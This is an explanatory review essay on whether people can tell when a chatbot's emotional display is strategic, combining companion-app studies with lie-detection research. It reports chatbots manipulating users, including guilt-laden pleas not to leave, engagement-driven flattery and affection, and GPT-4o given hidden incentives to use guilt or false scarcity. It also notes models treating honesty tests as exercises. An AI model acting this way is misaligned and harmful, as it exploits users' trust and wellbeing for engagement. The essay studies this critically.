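# Can people tell when a chatbot's emotional display is strategic?

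## What makes a chatbot's emotional display strategic?

Most chatbots now run on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text how to continue a passage plausibly. Their replies often express feeling. A general-purpose assistant may apologise for an error or admire a poem. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai, which companies sell as friends, partners or confidants, also express affection, jealousy and hurt. Psychologists have long studied whether people can tell when another person is faking an emotion. The question is harder to ask about a chatbot, because it is not obvious what faking would mean for a machine.

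A chatbot's emotional display is strategic when a designer, a training process or the model itself selected it for its effect on the user, and not because it matches a state or judgement of the system. For example, a user who types "I'm going to head off now" might get the reply "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", which *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) took from a commercial companion app and used in its experiments. The user can't tell from the words alone whether this reply is strategic, because that depends on why the app produced it.

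An emotional display is anything in the words, the tone of voice or an avatar's expression that presents the chatbot as feeling something. Whether something counts as an emotional display depends partly on the reader. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) gives the example "Thanks for creating me", which a reader can take as routine politeness or, if they assume it is sincere, as gratitude.

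### Where the strategy comes from

The simplest source of a strategic emotional display is an instruction from the company that runs the chatbot. The company usually gives the model a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's first message that the user normally doesn't see. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Ani, an animated girlfriend character. According to MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*, xAI's instructions describe the character as "expressive" and "codependent". If Ani begged a user to stay, those instructions would explain much of the behavior. The website of xAI's chatbot Grok later exposed several such prompts, as 404 Media reported in *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. The prompt for a conspiracy-theorist persona includes the line "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate."

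Training can produce the same plea even if no one asked for it. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a system on the companion app Chai. Its language model was tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. The model drafted several replies to each message. A second model, which had learned from millions of past conversations which replies users went on to answer, scored the drafts, and the app sent the one with the highest score. Conversations became up to 70% longer. The first model could have learned to plead with users not to leave from the many abandoned lovers in novels, and such a plea plausibly scores well because even a user who finds it absurd may reply.

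Meta went a step further and changed the model itself. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart emoji from users of the Meta AI chatbot, then used its predictions as one of three rewards, beside helpfulness and safety. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts collected 28% more of them in a live test, and the researchers found its tone more positive and "bubbly". When they pushed the reward too far, the model took to closing with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart to end a conversation warmly, so the affectionate goodbye was where the reward lay. Han and colleagues treat this as a fault to correct. (The same pressure can produce flattery.)

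Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026), in *Sweet Little Lies*, put this kind of strategy into a mathematical model. An emotional-support chatbot can send one of two messages, that the user is in a bad emotional state or in a good one, and the developer fixes during training how often each message follows each true state. The user is in a bad state with probability *p*, and keeps talking only if that probability, revised in the light of the message, reaches a threshold *x*. The developer wants the user to keep talking either way. When *p* is below *x*, the developer's best policy is to send "bad" to everyone who is in a bad state and also to this fraction of the people who are fine:

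$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-x}{x}$$

With *p* = 0.3 and *x* = 0.5, the fraction of healthy users misled is 3/7, or about 43%. Out of a hundred users, thirty get a true "bad" and another thirty get a false one. All sixty stay, whereas nobody would have stayed without a message. The users in this model know the policy exactly, but they can't tell true concern from false because both come in the same words. They know only that half of the "bad" messages are false. Users are harder to mislead when they have information of their own. If each user's own sense of how they feel is right 80% of the time, and the chatbot has to convince even those who feel fine, the share of healthy users it can mislead drops to about 11%. The model deals with claims about the user's feelings, not the chatbot's, but it shows that a chatbot's messages can be strategic without any intention on the machine's part, since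 a developer chose the two probabilities that determine them.

The remaining possibility is that the model forms a plan during the conversation. It detects that the user is leaving, infers that guilt might prevent it, and writes the plea for that reason. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) built something close to this. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a hidden incentive, a goal that the user did not know about. On every turn, they offered it three tactics drawn at random from a pool that included guilt, flattery and false scarcity, and it could pick one or none. In one of their illustrations, a chatbot with an incentive to increase dependence tells a lonely user "I can be the one place you come to". The model chose the tactic during the conversation, but the researchers supplied the goal, so the plan was only partly the model's own.

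Only a plan of that sort resembles what a human liar does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) summarises the standard philosophical view that to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief in someone. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) adds, for experimenters, that the deceiver must privately hold an accurate representation of the truth while misleading the other party. A model that learned to express love because users responded with hearts need not meet either condition. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) notes that philosophers disagree about whether deception has to be intentional, so one may still call such a display deceptive, but the intention, if there is one, belongs to a company.

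"I exist solely for you" could have arisen in any of these ways. It could also be imitation of romantic fiction that nobody selected for its effect, in which case it is not strategic. De Freitas and colleagues suspected that companies build in such appeals on purpose. A wellness app in their sample produced none, which is consistent with that suspicion, but also with the app's model simply having had different training. The researchers coded the wording of the replies, and wording alone can't show why a chatbot produced them.

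### What sincerity could mean for a machine

The natural opposite of a strategic display is a sincere one. Because nobody knows whether these systems feel anything, it matters how sincerity is defined. *Straight talk* (Eriksson, 2009) sets out the orthodox account, in which a speech act is sincere if and only if the speaker has the state of mind that the act expresses. "Thanks" expresses gratitude, so sincere thanks require gratitude. On this account, the companion's plea is sincere only if something in the system amounts to need.

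In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) hold that a machine's claims to emotion are inherently deceptive, whether or not the designer meant to deceive. They rank designs from level 0, with no humanlike claims, to level 3, where the system professes emotions and a lasting self. Their position seems somewhat inconsistent, since they call themselves agnostic about AI sentience in a footnote but say in the main text that machines cannot currently have emotions. If the agnosticism is right, a machine's claims to emotion are unverifiable, which is a weaker charge than calling them false. They also allow level 3 in rare emergencies, such as telling someone close to suicide, "I will miss you if you die". That display would be entirely strategic and meant to help the user.

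Eriksson also discusses cases that are problems for the orthodox account. In one, a man who wrongly believes that he likes cherries exclaims "Cherries, yummy". He doesn't actually like them, yet most people would hesitate to call him insincere. The philosopher Michael Ridge therefore argues that a sincere speaker must believe that he is in the state he takes his words to express. A looser version of this is more useful for chatbots. Praise for a poem would count as sincere if it matched the system's own assessment of the poem, whatever the system felt, if anything. This requires the system to have something like beliefs. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne think it likely that the models behind advanced chatbots have representations that are at least somewhat belief-like, and in *Chatting with Bots* they put chatbots in a middle category, "proto-assertors".

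Others think the word "strategic" does not apply. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that an apology needs a speaker who can take responsibility and commit to doing better, which chatbots cannot do. They call chatbot apologies "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* explains that bullshit is indifferent to the truth, whereas a liar cares enough about the truth to hide it. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, suggests more gently that people who talk with chatbots are engaged in make-believe. Magnus and colleagues grant that this reading may work for factual claims, because the pretence lets a reader learn about the world, but deny that it works for apologies, where the pretence is only about the chatbot.

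They concede that a chatbot would give users some information if it apologised more profusely for more serious mistakes and didn't apologise when it had made none. This concession deserves more weight than they give it, because it means a display can be informative without any feeling behind it, provided that it varies with something the system registers. We can therefore call a display sincere if it matches whatever state or judgement the system has, without settling whether the system feels anything. A chatbot that sends "I need you" to everybody who says goodbye fails this test, because the message doesn't depend on any such state or judgement.

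### Three judgements that come apart

A user who is wary of a chatbot might be judging whether they are talking to an AI, whether a statement is false, or whether an emotional display serves a hidden aim. Studies often fail to separate these judgments, and success at one does not carry over to another.

People who open a companion app generally know that they are talking to software, but this doesn't help them judge whether its plea is strategic. Checking for false statements helps only a little more. De Freitas and colleagues tested another farewell reply, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", which contains no false statement but still keeps people in the conversation. Eriksson retells an old story in which Saint Athanasius misled his persecutors with a true statement. They rowed towards him without recognising him and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He answered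 "Not far away" and rowed on.

An emotional display can also be insincere without seeming strategic. A bank's recorded apology for the wait on its telephone line expresses a regret that nobody feels, but hardly anyone would suspect a scheme behind it. A user who asks a chatbot to play a jealous partner is not misled about the software when it does so, although the company may still profit from the jealousy.

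### How an experimenter knows who was right

To score people's judgements, an experimenter must know whether a display or statement really was deceptive or strategic. With a chatbot, the usual method is to write the aim into the system prompt. Shen and colleagues did this in a study with 1,035 participants. The chatbot had a harmful hidden incentive in two of the six conditions, a benign one in two, and none in the other two. To check that the instructions had worked, two annotators read a small sample of 17 conversations and rated how far the chatbot pursued a hidden incentive. The ratings averaged 4.54 out of 5 where it had one and 1.42 where it did not. The annotators agreed well on that question (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on how manipulative the chatbot was (0.61). A hidden aim is easier to identify than manipulativeness, even for trained readers with plenty of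 time. The prompt also establishes only that the chatbot had an incentive in the conversation, not that every line served it, since the model could use no tactic in some turns.

Ground truth is much harder to get when the plan is the model's own. MASK, a test of honesty in language models, counts a reply as dishonest if it contradicts a fact in the system prompt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that when researchers asked larger and newer models whether MASK's prompts were convincing as real ones, the models generally answered that most were not. A model that takes the set-up for an exercise may be playing a part, so the contradiction alone doesn't show whether the model is being strategically deceptive.

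Once researchers know which conversations have a hidden aim, they can calculate how well users detect it. Suppose a user judges 100 conversations, of which 20 have a hidden aim, a base rate of 20%. The user flags 12 of those 20, a correct-detection rate of 60%, and 24 of the other 80, a false-alarm rate of 30%. Overall accuracy is 68%. A user who flagged nothing would score 80% while detecting nothing, so accuracy means little without the base rate. Chance is the performance of a judge whose answers are unrelated to the truth, which averages 50% accuracy when half the messages are deceptive.

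Most people lean towards believing what they hear. Truth bias is the tendency to judge messages honest more often than the evidence warrants, and it lowers correct detections and false alarms together. To separate that lean from real discrimination, researchers use sensitivity, written *d*′. They convert the two rates into positions on a bell curve and subtract:

$$d' = z(\text{correct detections}) - z(\text{false alarms})$$

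For the user above, sensitivity (*d*′) is about 0.78. For someone who flags 10% of conversations whether or not they have a hidden aim, it is zero. Sensitivity does not depend on the base rate, but the share of flags that are correct does. Only 12 of the 36 conversations the user flagged had a hidden aim. If half of all conversations had one, the same user would be right about two flags in three.

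Many chatbot studies report ratings of perceived manipulation rather than detection accuracy. Shen and colleagues asked "Overall, how manipulative do you think the conversational partner was", on a scale from 1 to 7. Such ratings may depend on tone, so a clumsy, needy reply with no strategy behind it can score higher than a polite, strategic one. In one experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people rated farewell messages from an invented company, so there was no real hidden aim for them to detect. An experimenter who knows whether each chatbot had a hidden aim can turn ratings into a detection score by choosing a cut-off, such as 5 or above, and counting the people on each side of it. The study must also include people whose chatbot had no hidden aim. Without them, the experimenter can't calculate a false-alarm rate, and an average of 5 might come from raters who would give a 5 to anything.

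## How well do people detect other people's lies?

People are only slightly better than guessing at telling whether a stranger is lying. The usual figure is 54% correct, where guessing would give 50%. It comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 206 documents dating from 1941 to 2005, about a third of them unpublished. In the experiments these documents reported, 24,483 people judged the honesty of 4,435 others.

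In a typical experiment, sixteen people each recorded a message about a minute long, and the experimenter had half of them lie. About forty strangers then watched the recordings and judged which messages were lies. They had no training or lie detector, and had to answer on the spot without looking anything up.

### The 54% figure

The judges recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. This is truth bias at work: they called about 56% of all messages true. Since they also mistook 39% of the truths for lies, their sensitivity was

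$$d' = z(0.47) - z(0.39) \approx -0.08 + 0.28 = 0.20$$

Bond and DePaulo calculated it separately for 207 groups of judges and got an average of 0.24. Both values are far below the 0.78 of the imaginary user who judged conversations for hidden aims.

With a sensitivity of 0.20, accusations are barely more accurate than random ones when lies are rare. If one message in ten is a lie, then out of 1,000 messages the judges would catch 47 of the 100 lies and wrongly flag 351 of the 900 truths. Only 47 of their 398 accusations, about 12%, would be right, compared with 10% if they accused people at random. These figures are only illustrative, because the rates behind them (47% of lies caught and 39% of truths wrongly flagged) are averages over many experiments, and judges who expected few lies would presumably accuse fewer people.

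Accuracy varies little between groups of judges. The best group scored 73% and the worst 31%, but fewer than one group in seven scored above 60%, and much of the spread is due to chance in small samples. Bond and DePaulo object to the common view that people can't detect lies. They point out that the gap between judgments of truths and of lies is about 0.4 standard deviations, measured against how much judges differ from one another, which is larger than roughly 60% of the effects social psychologists study. The percentages and the effect size are both correct, but the advantage over chance looks respectable on the second scale partly because judges differ so little. The percentage is more useful for deciding about a single message.

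People detect lies better when they can hear the speaker. Judges were right 50.5% of the time with silent video, 53.0% with audio alone, and 54.0% with both. In direct comparisons, people did worse with silent video than with a written transcript, and about as well with a transcript as with a full recording. *I Told You So!* (2026) also found no significant difference between formats in how well people told truths from lies. People who can only read a chatbot's messages therefore miss little that would help them detect a human liar.

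Taking part in the conversation makes people more trusting. Judges who talked with the speaker called 65% of messages true, compared with 56% for judges who watched the speaker talk with someone else. The 65% figure comes from only 13 groups. Controlled comparisons also found that judges who took part were more trusting than those who watched, but found no significant difference in how well they told lies from truths. In experiments, having seen the speaker before raised accuracy from 52% to 56%.

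### Confidence, experience and talent

People's confidence in their judgments about whether someone is lying is no guide to their accuracy. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) pooled 18 samples and found a correlation of .04 between confidence and accuracy, which is indistinguishable from zero. More confident judges were more likely to judge messages true, whether or not they were. Judges who had a closer relationship with the speaker were also more confident.

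Professional experience does little to improve lie detection. Bond and DePaulo identified 2,842 judges whose work should have taught them about lying, including police officers, psychiatrists and auditors. These experts were right 54.5% of the time and other judges 53.3%, and most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed for other differences between the studies. In the 20 comparisons where both groups assessed the same messages, the experts did no better. They were somewhat more suspicious, judging 52% of messages to be true, compared with 56% for other judges.

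In 2008, Bond and DePaulo analyzed 247 samples with 12,704 judges and found little evidence that a few people have a gift for detecting lies. Gifted judges who did well on one set of messages would also do well on another. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* reports that the consistency of judges' ability was .13, on a scale where 1 would mean that the same people always did best. Speakers differ far more than judges do. Some people look honest to almost everyone whether or not they are lying, and some awkward people look dishonest when telling the truth.

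### Why people believe what they hear

The communication researcher Timothy Levine has built a theory around truth bias. His *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* proposes that people believe one another unless something triggers suspicion, and that without a trigger they don't even consider the possibility of a lie. An experimenter who asks "Is this person lying?" supplies that trigger, so even 54% may overstate how well people detect lies. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) gives the example of research assistants who pose as fellow participants in psychology experiments. The real participants almost never suspect them, and Levine puts their accuracy at "near zero, not 54%".

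Levine used to regard this readiness to believe as lazy thinking and now regards it as sensible, because most people are honest most of the time. The figures from the meta-analysis support him. If *b* is the share of messages that are lies, the average laboratory judge is right this often:

$$0.47\,b + 0.61\,(1-b) = 0.61 - 0.14\,b$$

Someone who believes everything is right 1 − *b* of the time. The believer does better whenever lies make up less than about 45% of messages. With one lie in ten, the believer scores 90% and the laboratory judge 60%. (Accuracy isn't everything, of course, since one expensive lie can cost more than many needless doubts.)

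Levine concludes that accuracy at one base rate is of little use for predicting accuracy at another. This is a problem for the field because 343 of the 384 groups of judges in the meta-analysis saw exactly as many lies as truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examined Bond and DePaulo's data using truth-default theory, with the consequences of that even split as a main focus. The 54% averages quite different success rates for truths and lies, weighted as if people lied half the time.

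Making people suspicious does not make them better at telling lies from truths. In the experiments that Levine describes, suspicious judges caught more lies but also disbelieved more truths, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Street argues that people make informed guesses rather than believing by default. They rarely have good evidence about the particular speaker, so they rely on what they know about the situation, and in most situations the best guess is that people are honest. The two accounts differ about situations where lies are common, because informed guessers should lean towards disbelief there. Levine writes that he has never seen such a lean in his own data, even when he made participants highly suspicious. But in a survey of people whom fraudsters had approached, more had seen through the fraud than had fallen for it, and *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal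 cues to truths and deceit* interprets this as a lean towards disbelief. The evidence is weak, because people who never noticed that they had been defrauded could not report it.

Other psychologists put more weight on people's reluctance to accuse. Bond and DePaulo point out that calling a statement a lie means calling the speaker a liar, a serious charge that people avoid making. ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) go further and argue that people detect lies unconsciously, in bodily reactions for example, and become aware of them when being fooled would be worse than showing distrust. Levine disagrees, arguing that "the human unconscious is a believer."

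Why people tend to believe each other affects whether they will believe chatbots. If they hold back from doubting because an accusation would offend or damage a relationship, they should find it easier to doubt a machine, at least until they grow attached to it. If belief is the default, they will believe the machine too. Levine (2026) takes the second view in *Automated Trust*, which opens with students who used references that an AI system had made up. The story fits his theory, but students in a hurry may not have cared whether the references existed.

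### When people do much better

The strongest evidence that people can detect lies well comes from experiments in which the judge can question the speaker. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information Rather than Passive Behavioral Observation*, Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014) had an expert interview 33 students, some of whom had cheated during a study. The expert judged all 33 correctly. Five other experts then conducted 89 interviews and were right about cheating in 97.8% of them. Students who only watched recordings were right 79.1% of the time for the first set of interviews and 93.6% for a sample of the second.

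According to The Psychologist, only four of the first 33 students had cheated, so a judge who called everybody honest would have scored 88%. The expert identified the cheaters by getting them to confess, not by reading guilt in their faces. He told the students that there would be an investigation if they had cheated to sabotage the study, but that cheating for money wouldn't be so bad. All four cheaters confessed, and none of the honest students did. The experiment shows that a skilled questioner can get people to tell the truth, which is a different ability from spotting a lie.

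Outside the laboratory, too, people seldom catch a lie by watching the liar. They told researchers that they had discovered lies through physical evidence, third parties and confessions, often days or months later. Police interviewers can use such information by withholding what they know and seeing whether the suspect contradicts it. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) puts the accuracy of expert questioning at up to 77%. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, advises interviewers to investigate before they interview, because background knowledge helps them ask better questions and notice implausible answers. His example is a paper in which people detect deception with 36% accuracy. Someone who knows the field will suspect that result because so few experiments come out that far below chance, while a newcomer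 will see only a poor score.

Knowing the speaker's motive can help even more than questioning. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) set up an incentive that predicted who would lie, and judges who knew about it told lies from truths almost perfectly. A further experiment confirmed that the speakers' behaviour did not reveal who was lying. Yet when judges had access to both the incentive and the behaviour, some ignored the incentive and relied on the uninformative behaviour. The near-perfect score depended on an incentive designed to separate liars from truth tellers, and motives rarely separate them so clearly. A companion app's maker profits from keeping users whether or not a particular message is strategic, so knowing this gives users a reason for general caution but doesn't help them identify which messages to doubt.

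There is also some evidence that people detect lies better when they ignore almost everything except how detailed a statement is. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, asked people to rate only detail, because truthful accounts tend to contain more of it. In the first four of their nine studies, people who judged honesty in their own way performed at chance, while ratings of detail (or of checkable detail) clearly separated truths from lies. In a live test, interviewers questioned 44 people and believed anyone who scored six or more out of ten for detail. They were right about 91% of the truth tellers and 67% of the liars, a sensitivity of about 1.8. That is far above 0.20, but if only one person in ten were lying, more than half of the interviewers' accusations would be false.

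Later results are mixed. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated part of the work with 549 people. Those who had an explicit rule for turning detail into a verdict scored 67%, those who weighed four cues scored 64%, and those who judged detail without a rule scored 62%. Judging detail alone was therefore hardly more accurate than weighing four cues, though all three groups did better than the usual 54%. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, observers who received no advice recognised a lying interviewee 43% of the time, while those told to look for detail did so only 23% of the time. Since there was only one liar, that person's style may explain much of the result, because the advice can only work on liars who give little detail.

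Most of these methods suit factual claims much better than emotional ones. A questioner can check "I was at home on Tuesday" against a neighbour's account or a phone record, but has very little to check "I missed you" against, whether a person or a chatbot says it.

### Laboratory lies and real ones

Critics have long complained that the lies in these experiments are trivial. Students tell them to strangers because a researcher asked them to, and in more than half of the groups the speakers had no particular reason to care whether they were believed. Real liars may have a marriage or a prison sentence at stake, and the strain might make their lies easier to detect.

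Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis found that speakers' motivation to be believed made little difference to how well people detected their lies. In experiments that varied this motivation, lies by motivated speakers were slightly easier to tell from truths, but across the whole literature accuracy was about the same with motivation (53.9%) as without it (53.4%). Motivation mainly made speakers look less honest, even when they were telling the truth. Researchers have also studied the lies of murderers and lies between lovers, and accuracy stayed within a few points of 50%. The judges' own lack of motivation doesn't seem to explain the result either. Only about 12% of the groups in the meta-analysis had a special incentive to judge correctly, but *Why Don't People Lie More* describes a newer experiment that rewarded people for judging 200 videos correctly, and they still did little better than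 chance.

Bond and DePaulo themselves raise the more serious objection, that real lies could be easier to detect than laboratory ones. Laboratory judges don't know what the speaker stands to gain and can't wait for evidence. The experimenter also makes speakers lie, including people who would normally refuse, whereas in ordinary life some people lie much more than others, and their acquaintances may know who they are. On the other hand, real liars can choose when to lie and to whom, and nobody warns their victims that a lie may be coming. In the fraud survey, people who had escaped said that knowing about fraud had protected them in roughly half of cases. This suggests that knowledge of a scheme helps, though people may misremember what saved them.

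The 54% figure is therefore a good estimate of how accurately people can tell lies from truths when they have only a stranger's words and manner to go on, but not of how many lies they eventually discover. A user who wonders mid-conversation whether a chatbot's concern is strategic mostly has only its words and manner to go on too. But Bond and DePaulo left out every study in which people judged emotions, even emotions that someone was trying to hide, so people might still notice a forced smile when they can't tell whether a statement like "I was at home" is true.

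## Can people see when another person's emotion is false?

People tell real laughs and smiles from fake ones somewhat more accurately than they tell truths from lies. *The Perception of Spontaneous and Volitional Laughter Across 21 Societies* (Bryant, Fessler and colleagues, 2018) found that listeners could tell a real laugh from a fake one 64% of the time, compared with the usual 54% for telling truths from lies. It is less clear whether people do as well when someone fakes an emotion for gain. That depends on whether the emotion the person is hiding leaves traces that others can see or hear.

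### How a hidden emotion might leak

Charles Darwin suggested that people can't completely suppress some of the facial movements that go with emotion, and can't produce others at will. Ten Brinke, Porter and Baker (2011) call these two claims the inhibition hypothesis. Ekman and Friesen (1969), in *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception*, extended the idea from the face to the whole body and explained why some parts should reveal more than others.

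A depressed patient who wants to leave hospital may try to hide her misery when it starts to show in her face, hands and feet. She suppresses what she can and also acts cheerful, because a blank face would look odd and wouldn't get her discharged. To do both, she has to know what her body is doing. People know their own faces best, because others watch faces and comment on them, and hardly anyone comments on feet. She therefore controls her face closely, her hands less and her feet least, so her misery shows in a restless foot or in fingers that tear at a nail. Ekman and Friesen called such a sign "leakage" if it revealed the hidden emotion, and a "deception clue" if it showed only that something was wrong. Later researchers often use "leakage" for both.

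On this account, people deceive better with the face than with any other part of the body, but the face can still give them away in two ways. Facial muscles move so fast that an expression can begin before the person notices and stops it, leaving a brief flicker that psychologists now call a microexpression. A fake expression can also be slightly wrong, like a smile that lasts too long.

The theory applies only if the person's inner state differs from the one on display and at least one channel, such as the face, voice or hands, is partly outside the person's control. A chatbot may meet neither condition. Ekman and Friesen allowed for people who hardly leak at all. Actors have trained themselves to control what others can't, and a con man who feels no guilt about lying has less to hide. Ekman and Friesen also expected leakage through the hands and feet to fade as people learned about it.

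Their own evidence was limited. They showed silent films of psychiatric patients to viewers who didn't know the people filmed were patients. Some viewers saw only the head and others only the body. One patient, recovering from an acute psychosis, claimed to be well but was still anxious and confused. Among viewers who saw her head, 70% described her as cheerful and 52% as honest. Among those who saw her body, 11% described her as cheerful and 28% as honest, and they chose "tense" far more often. These results fit the theory, but the experiments used only three films of two patients, and bodies may look less cheerful than faces even when nobody is hiding anything.

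### The search for traces

Liars mostly behave the same as people who are telling the truth, or only slightly differently, which is evidence against the idea that emotions leak. In 2003 Bella DePaulo and colleagues reviewed 158 possible cues to lying from 120 studies. Most of the cues had little or no relation to lying, according to *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011). Liars didn't reliably fidget, blush or look away. Their voices were slightly higher and their pupils wider, which suggests some tension. Their accounts were also less detailed (a correlation of −.20 with lying, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one) and less plausible (−.11). Ekman and Friesen's theory should do best on foot and leg movements, but in 28 studies these had a correlation of only −.07 with lying, so liars moved their feet slightly less than truth tellers did.

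Most of those lies were about facts or opinions, and the liars may have felt very little. Porter and ten Brinke looked for leaked emotion more directly in *Reading Between the Lies* (2008). They showed people disgusting, sad, frightening, happy and neutral images, and asked them to respond genuinely, fake an emotion they didn't feel, keep a blank face, or cover one emotion with another. The researchers then examined 697 expressions frame by frame, at thirty frames a second. When people covered one emotion with another, they showed more expressions that didn't fit than when they responded genuinely.

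Faces can reveal hidden emotion, but microexpressions seem to be a poor place to look for it. Porter and ten Brinke defined them as lasting between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second. Porter's group later analysed 1,711 expressions and found no full-face microexpressions, and only a quarter of the participants showed even a partial one. In a mock-crime experiment, brief negative expressions did distinguish liars from truth tellers, but this was when researchers counted expressions lasting up to 0.4 or 0.5 seconds, well beyond the usual limit. Zloteanu, Bull and colleagues found that skill at reading such brief expressions had no relation to accuracy in detecting lies, and that more empathetic people were less accurate.

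Perhaps people reveal more of what they really feel when more is at stake. Dalhousie University (2008), where Porter worked, publicised the case of a man named White, who had made a public plea over his missing wife after killing her. Porter's team went through the footage frame by frame and found hints of anger and disgust. Porter argued that a liar facing life in prison will give himself away because nobody can completely control their face. But most of the public had supported White and hadn't noticed these hints, and the researchers presumably knew he was guilty when they looked for them.

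ten Brinke and Porter (2012), in *Cry Me a River*, made a proper comparison, using honest and deceptive pleas from 78 people. The deceivers showed less convincing grief than the honest pleaders, and traces of happiness appeared on their faces. These were full expressions that lasted nearly a second or longer, and microexpressions were no more common among the deceivers. This is the best evidence that a strong emotion can leak in real life. It may exaggerate how often that happens, since researchers can only study the deceivers who were eventually caught.

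A much broader test gives the theory little support. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, collected 144 samples of liars and truth tellers in which researchers had used an equation to predict lying from several cues at once. If strong emotion leaks, these equations should work better on emotional lies. The predictions correlated .55 with actual lying when the speakers felt strong emotion and .51 when they didn't. The correlation was .56 for lies about feelings, attitudes or opinions and .52 for lies about facts. Neither difference was statistically significant. A powerful motive to be believed also made no significant difference, much as in Bond and DePaulo's analysis.

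Hartwig and Bond suggest that pressure affects honest people too. An innocent suspect in a police interview is also frightened, so fear doesn't distinguish the guilty. This explains interrogations well, but it applies less well to a fake declaration of love, since a sincere lover isn't necessarily under the same strain. Only 23 of the samples concerned feelings, attitudes or opinions, so a modest advantage in detecting emotional lies could have gone unnoticed.

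The equations would classify about 68% of new messages correctly, so behaviour contains more information about lying than the 54% figure suggests. But researchers needed a large set of similar messages that they already knew to be true or false to extract that information, and nobody has such a set in an ordinary conversation.

### Laughs, smiles and tears

Bryant and colleagues played 36 laughs by American women to 884 people in 21 societies. Half the laughs came from conversations between friends, and half from women whom a researcher had told, without warning, "now laugh". Listeners told the two kinds apart with 64% accuracy overall, ranging from 56% to 69% across societies. They recognised both kinds about equally often, so 64% corresponds to a sensitivity (*d*′) of about 0.72, three times the 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo found for lies.

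How well people can tell real facial expressions from false ones varies a great deal with the emotion. In *Children can discriminate the authenticity of happy but not sad or fearful facial expressions*, 57 adults took the same test as the children. Guessing would score .50, and the adults scored .89 for happy faces, .68 for sad ones and .43 for fearful ones. The score for fearful faces was not reliably different from guessing. In *Dynamic Displays Enhance the Ability to Discriminate Genuine and Posed Facial Expressions*, people were better at detecting real amusement, surprise and disgust in moving faces than in still ones.

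People can hear something false in acted crying as well. In *The neural basis of authenticity recognition in laughter and crying*, Kosilo, Costa and colleagues (2021) asked 32 listeners to rate how authentic laughs and cries sounded. Acted ones scored 1.14 points lower on average than real ones. But cries, real or acted, also scored 0.91 points lower than laughs, so the listeners doubted a good deal of real distress. Because the study measured ratings rather than correct answers, it gives no percentage to compare with 54%. There seems to be no comparable large test for remorse, which judges and parole boards have to assess.

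People do beat 54% with laughter, happy faces and sad faces, but these tests are probably easier than real life. The women who laughed on request had no reason to fool anyone and no time to prepare. They were also different women from those who laughed with friends, so listeners may have heard differences between the two groups as well as between real and fake laughter. The experimenters also told listeners in advance that some laughs were fake and how they had obtained them. Someone who fakes affection to get money gives no such warning and can practise first.

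Posed faces also tend to be clearer than natural ones. In *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions*, Cong, Yurdum and colleagues (2025) filmed people recalling emotional events from their lives and then acting out the same emotions. Across three studies, 2,408 viewers named the emotion much more accurately when it was posed. They weren't judging whether it was real, but the result suggests that viewers in an experiment who are looking for fakes might spot them by their unusual clarity, while viewers who aren't looking may simply recognize the emotion.

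Some tests are also easy because researchers selected the "genuine" smiles by a feature that people tend to take as a sign of a genuine smile, crinkled skin around the eyes. Zloteanu and Krumhuber (2021), in *Expression Authenticity*, point out that such a test measures whether people notice a feature of the face, not whether they know what the other person feels. They also report that research has found no strong support for "reliable muscles", which supposedly move only when someone feels the emotion. If people can crinkle their eyes at will, a good actor can fool anyone who relies on that feature.

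Many strategic emotions don't fit either category in these experiments. Zloteanu and Krumhuber mention people who are really amused but deliberately laugh harder because they are in company. A salesman who quite likes a customer but acts as if he adores her presents the same problem, because no muscle movement or sound would show how much of the liking is real.

People can lose their advantage over guessing when the task is closer to detecting deception. Psychologists at Tilburg and Leiden asked people to judge others who were either feeling an emotion or simulating it. When asked directly who was being deceptive, the judges couldn't tell. But their ratings of what each person was feeling differed between the two groups, at least for some emotions, so they had apparently noticed a difference that they didn't use when judging deception.

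### Weak cues or bad judges?

Psychologists used to blame poor lie detection largely on false stereotypes about how liars behave. In a survey of 58 countries, averted gaze was the most frequently mentioned sign of lying in 51 of them, but its correlation with actual lying is only .05. By this explanation, teaching people more reliable signs should help them detect lies.

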